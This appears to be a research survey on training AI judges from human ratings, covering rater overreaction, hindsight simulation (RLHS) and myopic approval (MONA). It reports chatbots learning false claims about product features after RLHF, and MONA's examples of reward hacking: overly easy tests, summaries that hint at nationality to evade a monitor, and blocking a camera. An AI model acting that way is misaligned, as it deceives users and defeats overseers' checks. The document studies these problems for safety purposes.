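These results may overstate how well AI systems could replace a rater's forecast. Many of the questions come from prediction markets, and the systems receive the current market price. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, calculated that none of the 527 forecasters on ForecastBench, human or AI, had reliably beaten the price it was given. A judge of business advice has no market price and must also predict what would happen if someone followed the advice. If nobody follows it, that prediction is often impossible to check.

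Testing a forecaster on old questions is risky too, because its training data may contain the answers. In *Fake Date Tests*, Eliseev and Seleznev (2026) tested models for such hindsight in forecasts of past economic data, and none passed. A developer can avoid this by using questions that are still open, or artificial series whose future values nobody has seen.

### Judges that learn from human ratings

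Developers often train AI judges on human ratings, so a judge may learn the raters' overreaction along with their values. If 62% of raters prefer A to B, a judge trained to predict their choices will also favour A, and may do so every time. More copies of the judge would not help, because they would all share the error.

Gao and colleagues argue that training on human feedback can strengthen a habit of extrapolation that models first learn from financial news and investment forums, but they did not measure this. Results from Bini and colleagues give some reason to doubt that the effect is strong. Larger and newer models gave more humanlike answers to questions about preferences, such as attitudes to risk, which the researchers suspect is partly due to human feedback. However, the same models gave more rational answers to questions about beliefs. If human feedback passed on people's forecasting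 errors as readily as their preferences, the answers about beliefs should have become more humanlike too, unless the models' greater ability outweighed the effect. This possibility is hard to rule out, because larger models differ in much more than their exposure to human feedback.

The objection has less force against a forecaster trained on outcomes. In a second experiment, Gao and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-32B on actual monthly share returns. Before fine-tuning, each extra percentage point in the latest month's return raised the model's forecast by 0.39 points. Afterwards, it lowered the forecast by 0.12 points, because the training data contained short-term reversals. A developer could therefore have people, or a judge trained on their ratings, rate how good each outcome would be, and take the probabilities from a separate model trained on actual outcomes.

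A developer could test whether a judge has inherited the error by having it forecast a series with a rho of 0, before and after training on human ratings, and comparing how much its forecasts follow the latest value. Nobody appears to have published such a comparison.

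## Rating after the outcome is known

Even if a developer corrects or replaces a rater's forecast, someone still has to make one. The developer can avoid this by asking for ratings only after the consequences are known. Once next week's scores for the two coding assistants are in, a rater can judge how good those scores are without predicting anything, so overreaction in predictions no longer affects the rating.

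### Foresight and hindsight value

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, consider a user who talks to an AI system and then acts on what it said, for example by buying a television. How good the conversation was depends on what happens afterwards. In simplified form, they define two ways to value it:

foresight value = sum of (probability the user gives each possible state of the world × how well things then turn out)

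hindsight value = sum of (probability a separate model of the world gives each state × how well things then turn out)

The foresight value uses the user's probabilities, which the conversation shapes, so a system can raise that value without improving anything. But the developer can withhold the conversation from the separate model, so that nothing the system says changes that model's probabilities.

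Suppose a shopper needs a television with 8K resolution. A set with 8K is worth 1 to the shopper, a set without it is worth −1, and buying nothing is worth 0. The cheapest set has a 30% chance of having 8K.

| What the chatbot says | What the shopper does | Foresight value | Hindsight value |
|---|---|---|---|
| The set has a 30% chance of having 8K | Leaves | 0 | 0 |
| The set certainly has 8K | Buys | 1 | −0.4 |

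Training on foresight ratings would teach the chatbot to make the false claim, and training on hindsight ratings would teach it not to. False hopes affect the hindsight value only through what the shopper does, and here they lead to a bad purchase.

The same reasoning should apply to overreaction, although Liang and colleagues don't discuss it. Assistant A's surprising improvement raises the rater's forecast to 4, but A's score next week will still be 2 on average. An assistant would also gain nothing by starting poorly to stage an improvement, because a poor start doesn't raise the later score that the rater sees.

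Most outcomes aren't final, so a rater who has seen one year of a shop's accounts may still have to guess at the next. Liang and colleagues prove a limit on how much the unseen part can matter. If a rater sees N further periods and counts only those, the gap in value between two options is wrong by at most:

gamma^(N + 1) × (highest reward − lowest reward) / (1 − gamma)

With a discount factor (gamma) of 0.9 and rewards between 0 and 1, the limit on the raters' error is 9 without hindsight, about 3.1 after 10 periods of hindsight and less than 0.05 after 50. If raters also guess the rewards they haven't yet seen, and their guesses are possible values, the limit doubles but shrinks just as quickly.

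### How hindsight simulation works

Reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation (RLHS) does not wait for real outcomes. AI models act out what happens after the advice. In the shopping version, the procedure is:

1. The chatbot sees three versions of a product, each with a price and eight features, some of them unspecified. A simulated customer needs one particular feature, cannot see which versions have it, and asks the chatbot.
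2. The customer reasons in writing about the chatbot's answers, then buys one version or none.
3. A world model, an AI model that simulates consequences, reveals whether the purchase has the required feature.
4. The customer goes through this in two shops and chooses the one with the better service, taking the outcomes into account.
5. The developer trains the chatbot on many such choices, either through a reward model or directly.

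The ordinary RLHF version leaves out the third step, so the customer chooses between the shops without knowing how the purchases turned out.

Liang and colleagues trained two small chatbots that are now old, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B, in three settings (shopping, restaurant recommendations and advice on online courses), with 10,000 comparisons for each setting. They used a larger model, Llama-3.1-70B, as both customer and world model, so no person rated anything during training.

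They measured true utility much as in the television example. An unsuitable purchase scores −1 and no purchase scores 0. A suitable purchase scores the lowest price among suitable versions divided by the price paid, with a maximum of 1. The table shows the results for Llama-2-7B in the shopping setting, with satisfaction also on a scale from −1 to 1.

| Training | Simulated satisfaction | True utility |
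|---|---|---|
| Immediate ratings | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| Hindsight ratings, outcomes simulated by Llama-3.1-70B | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| Hindsight ratings, outcomes simulated by the chatbot's own model | 0.49 | 0.12 |

With training on immediate ratings, customers were almost perfectly satisfied, but their average true utility was −0.71, so at least 71% of them must have bought something unsuitable. With hindsight ratings, the average was positive, even with the weaker simulator, but still far below 1. In the other two settings, training on immediate ratings also raised satisfaction and lowered true utility, while hindsight ratings improved utility.

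### The study with people

Liang and colleagues then tested two versions of Llama-3-8B with 200 people, one trained on immediate ratings and the other on hindsight ratings. Each person received a shopping task with a required feature, questioned one of the chatbots and decided whether to buy. They rated the service from 1 to 5, and buyers then learned whether the product met the requirement. Everyone rated the service again, and buyers chose whether to keep the product or return it.

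| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings (RLHF) | Trained on hindsight ratings (RLHS) |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 0.64 | 0.23 |

A developer could not tell which chatbot was better from ratings given before the outcome was known. Among users of the RLHF chatbot, these ratings did not correlate significantly with true utility, so even a very satisfied customer might have bought the wrong product.

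The differences in the last three rows are large and unlikely to be due to chance. However, people tested only the finished chatbots, and all the ratings used for training came from an AI model, so the study doesn't show that hindsight ratings from people would train a better system. In a separate check with ten scenarios, the AI rater preferred the same shop as the majority of 30 people every time. That is encouraging, but an AI rater that agreed with the majority only 74% of the time would still have had a one in twenty chance of matching it in all ten.

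The tasks also suited the method unusually well. Participants had one strict requirement, and those who bought something found out immediately whether they had met it. Advice on whether to close a shop has no such clear test.

### False claims and misread facts

The customers in these experiments made bad forecasts largely because the chatbot gave them false information. *Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up by much the same group, examined what the chatbots claimed about the required feature. When Llama-3-8B's information did not specify whether a product had the feature, the model claimed that it did in 20.9% of cases before RLHF and 84.5% afterwards. When its information showed that the feature was missing, false claims rose from 11.8% to 67.9%. The model's internal probabilities suggested that it had mainly stopped reporting the facts, rather than becoming much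 more confused about them.

Overreacting raters, by contrast, can have true information and make too much of it. Hindsight should help with both false claims and overreaction, since both distort the rating by distorting the forecast, but the experiments support this only for false claims. Training a system to tell the truth would not be enough, because an honest system could still benefit from overreaction.

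*RLHS* appeared in the proceedings of a computational linguistics conference in July 2026. The follow-up used the same RLHF chatbots, so it adds evidence that immediate ratings do harm but does not retest the remedy. Nobody outside the group appears to have repeated the hindsight experiments.

### The price of real outcomes

Real outcomes don't require the simulator, but they include luck. If actual scores again vary around the correct forecasts (2 for A and 2.5 for B) with a standard deviation of 2, B scores higher than A in only 57% of comparisons between one outcome of each. The table compares the average of many outcomes with a majority vote of raters who have a theta of 1 and see no outcomes.

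| Pairs of outcomes, or number of raters | Chance that the average outcome favours B | Chance that most overreacting raters favour B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 57% | 38% |
| 9 | 70% | 22% |
| 45 | 88% | 5% |
| 87 | 95% | 1% |

Outcomes are unreliable in small numbers but become more accurate as they accumulate, whereas foresight ratings become more reliably wrong. The number of pairs needed for a 95% chance of the right answer is:

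pairs = 2 × (1.645 × standard deviation / gap)²

The gap here is 0.5, which requires 87 pairs. A gap of 0.25 would require about 350, and a gap of 2 only six. Each pair must be a fresh outcome, because 87 people who rate the same lucky week will all see the same luck. Rating in hindsight therefore requires more data in close cases, which are also the ones that mild overreaction is most likely to reverse.

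The way raters report their judgments matters too. Suppose a risky piece of advice turns out better than a safe one by 1 in 95 cases out of 100, and worse by 50 in the other five. The risky advice is worth 1.55 less on average. With beta at 1, raters who see the outcomes choose it 73% of the time when it goes well and almost never when it goes badly, or 69% of the time overall. A reward model fitted to these choices without information about the outcomes would favour the risky advice, even with unlimited data, because each disaster counts as only one lost comparison. The developer should therefore first learn how good each outcome is, then average those values, weighted by how often the outcomes occur.

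### Outcomes that come late or never

Delay is already a problem for systems that recommend videos or products. *Self-Evolving Recommendation System* (2026) says that developers can judge users' real satisfaction only from sparse, noisy behaviour over days or weeks. *Position* (2026), which argues for training language models to improve people's well-being, says that companies rarely measure longer-term outcomes and find them hard to turn into frequent training signals. A business plan may take years to succeed or fail, and by then the developer may have replaced the system that wrote it. The old outcomes would still show what people value, but they would be weaker evidence of how well the new system's plans work.

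One response is to predict the later outcome from early signs. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026) describes a recommender that adds learned predictions of later behaviour to predictions of immediate engagement. Its developers weighted these predictions to keep immediate engagement steady while improving retention. The reward again depends on a forecast, but the forecast comes from a model trained on past outcomes, so the developers can measure its errors. The choice of outcome still matters, since a person may keep returning to a service that does them no good.

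Other outcomes are never seen; a shopkeeper who follows advice to close will not find out what next year's sales would have been. Liang and colleagues found a small example of the harm this can do. A customer needed a dishwasher with adjustable racks, and two models had them, at $950 and $770. A chatbot trained with hindsight told the customer that only the $950 model was suitable. The customer bought it and found that the racks were adjustable, but the outcome did not reveal that the $770 model had them too.

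In that training run, customers learned only about the product they had bought, a setup Liang and colleagues call partial hindsight. Their alternative, oracle hindsight, reveals the full information and would have exposed the omission. A developer can provide oracle hindsight when a computer holds all the facts, as in the simulated shop. With real advice, the developer could randomly give similar users different recommendations and compare the average results, but this would be wrong if one recommendation were likely to hurt people.

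### Judging a decision by its luck

People often judge the quality of a decision by its result, a habit called outcome bias. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated part of a classic 1988 study of this bias with 692 participants. Everyone read about a man with heart trouble who could have an operation that would relieve his pain and add five years to his life expectancy, but that kills 8% of patients. Either the man or his doctor decided to go ahead. The researchers told participants at random that the operation had succeeded or failed, then asked them to rate the decision from −3 to 3.

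The average rating was 1.78 after a success and 0.68 after a failure, although the decision was the same. The difference was 0.77 standard deviations when the patient had decided and 1.10 when the doctor had. Among the 44 people who said that outcomes shouldn't count, it was still 0.64. Most participants thought outcomes should count, so many of them would not have considered the difference a mistake. The study used a single scenario. It also had no group that wasn't told the outcome, so it can't show whether success raises ratings or failure lowers them.

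Outcome bias matters less for a learned reward than for a doctor's reputation. If ratings depended only on success or failure, an operation that fails 8% of the time would get an average rating of 1.69, and one that fails 20% of the time would get 1.56. The safer operation ranks higher once there are enough cases for luck to average out.

The bias is more dangerous when raters use a single outcome to judge how well the system will do in future, because they are then forecasting again. A lucky result is weak evidence, to which people overreact. A developer can reduce this risk by asking raters how good the result was, rather than how wise the advice was or how capable the system seems. Aiyer and colleagues cite an experiment by Sezer and others in which drawing attention to the decision-makers' intentions reduced outcome bias. But that remedy encourages raters to judge a decision by how it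 was likely to turn out, which again requires a forecast.

### Errors in the simulator

Simulating outcomes avoids delay and can show the results of choices nobody made, but it works only as well as the simulator, which in RLHS has to imitate both people and the world.

AI models imitate people imperfectly. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, had 451 people play the customer in 165 airline and shopping tasks, then compared them with 31 simulated users. The simulated users were too cooperative, gave complete information early and rarely objected to mistakes. They also rated the service too highly. The best simulator scored 76.0 on a scale of resemblance to human users, compared with 92.7 for people. More capable models were not reliably more realistic.

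*ARGUS* (2026) found that in 48% to 61% of the successes recorded with ordinary simulators, the simulated user had broken the rules of the task, for example by revealing key information too early. A system trained on those successes could learn to exploit the simulator.

In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) trained copies of one assistant with different simulated users, then had 283 people compare the results. The copy trained with a language model told to play a user beat the original assistant in 51% of comparisons, no better than chance. The copy trained with a simulator fitted to real users' messages won 58%. In automated tests, using a larger model as the simulator helped only when it had been fitted to real messages. A developer who wants to simulate raters should therefore collect some real decisions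 and ratings first.

Simulation was easy in the shopping experiment because the simulator only had to check whether a product had a feature. Simulating the consequences of closing a shop would require forecasting sales, and AI forecasters can overreact too. If the simulator overreacted, the developer would only have moved the error from the rater to the simulator.

Liang and colleagues argue that an inaccurate world model gives the chatbot no incentive to distort anything, because the model's errors don't depend on what the chatbot says. The argument is convincing when the system only gives advice, but it does not hold if the simulator predicts the system's future work from its past results, which the system can influence. A simulator with diagnostic expectations would reward an improvement the system had staged, just as an overreacting rater would.

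### The case for approving each step in advance

Some researchers object to using outcomes at all. In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) argue that a system trained on long-run outcomes can learn to earn high reward in ways people neither want nor notice. They are most concerned about multi-step reward hacking, in which several steps together earn an undeserved reward that no single step could earn.

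Ordinary reinforcement learning encourages this because it gives early steps credit for later rewards. Farquhar and colleagues propose to train each step only on its own reward:

reward for a step = immediate reward + approval

In myopic optimization with non-myopic approval, the approval is an overseer's estimate of how much a step improves future prospects. The overseer must make this estimate without seeing the step's real consequences. The system can still learn to work towards distant goals, but only through steps whose value the overseer can recognise in advance.

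The researchers compared it with ordinary reinforcement learning in three settings, using the same rewards for both methods in each.

| Task | What ordinary training taught | What MONA taught |
|---|---|---|
| Write tests for a program, then write the program | Write tests that are too easy, then a poor program that passes them | Write better tests and a program that works better |
| Summarise a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then decide on the loan from the summary | Hint at the nationality through the tone of the summary | Decide without using nationality |
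| Push one box into a hole while a camera watches | Block the camera and push in two boxes | Push in one box |

In the loan task, the researchers made the correct decision depend on nationality, so a system could get more reward by using nationality without a monitor detecting it. The system described the same finances as reassuring for a Welsh teacher and worrying for an English one.

In another version of this experiment, a frozen copy of the model made the loan decision from each summary, and the quality of that decision was used as the approval for the summary. The hidden hints returned, even though the researchers still trained one step at a time. This matters for hindsight simulation because a simulated customer in RLHS has a similar role to the frozen copy. The developer can hide the conversation from the world model, but the customer has to see it, so a chatbot might learn wording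 that steers simulated customers towards whatever the outcome measure rewards.

Farquhar and colleagues agree that RLHS addresses a real problem, but they classify telling people what they want to hear as a single-step hack. They expect foresight ratings, combined with other remedies for single-step hacks, to be safer for future systems that are much more capable than people. They don't recommend their method for current systems because they think these are weak enough for developers to detect and correct most reward hacking. The method also prevents a system from learning an excellent strategy if the overseer doesn't see its merits.

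This approach has a serious drawback when raters overreact, because no outcome corrects a mistaken forecast when the reward comes from approval. If overseers overreact and expect more from A than from B, training will favour A for as long as they expect more from it. If the reward came from real outcomes, the mistake would do no lasting harm, since the outcomes would eventually show that B is better. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that their method still leaves a system with an incentive to make a rater expect good results.

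They did test inaccurate foresight in the box-pushing task, by adding random noise to correct approvals. Even with a lot of noise, the system could do the task without cheating at some planning horizon, although noisier approval required a longer one. This is weak evidence about overreaction, because overreaction is a systematic error and the noise was random.

On the other hand, the method should discourage staged improvement when overseers approve each step separately. A poor first draft would earn low approval, and the system would get no credit for the overseer's pleasant surprise at the later revision. Staging could still increase the system's reward if the draft and its revision were part of a single step. This too is an inference, since the experiments did not include overseers who overreact.

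Farquhar and colleagues list several ways to produce the approval, from safest to riskiest. The last column of the table is inferred from how each method works.

| Source of the approval | Protection against multi-step hacking | Whose overreaction affects the reward |
|---|---|---|
| The overseer predicts how they would finish the task themselves | Strongest | The overseer's |
| The overseer predicts how useful the step will be to the system | Strong | The overseer's |
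| A better forecaster, such as a prediction market, makes the prediction | Weaker | The forecaster's |
| The overseer finishes the task in a simulation | Weaker still | The simulator's, if it has to forecast |
| The AI system finishes the task in a simulation | Little | The simulator's, if it has to forecast |
| The system finishes the task in reality | None | Nobody's, if the outcome is final |

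Using a better forecaster can bring back reward hacking. In the loan task, traders in a prediction market might notice the hidden nationality and correctly predict a high reward. The overseer would then approve the summary without knowing why the predicted reward was high.

In a small follow-up, *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, Heath (2026) rechecked the published data for the box-pushing task, where ordinary training led to cheating in 91.5% of cases and MONA with perfect approval in none. Heath then replaced the perfect approval with a model that had learned to recognise good and bad behaviour. The best version never cheated, but it did the task as intended only 11.9% of the time, compared with 99.9% under perfect approval. Heath's training runs had at most about 3,000 steps, against roughly a million in the original work, so the low figure is probably due more to too little training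 than to a flaw in learned approval.
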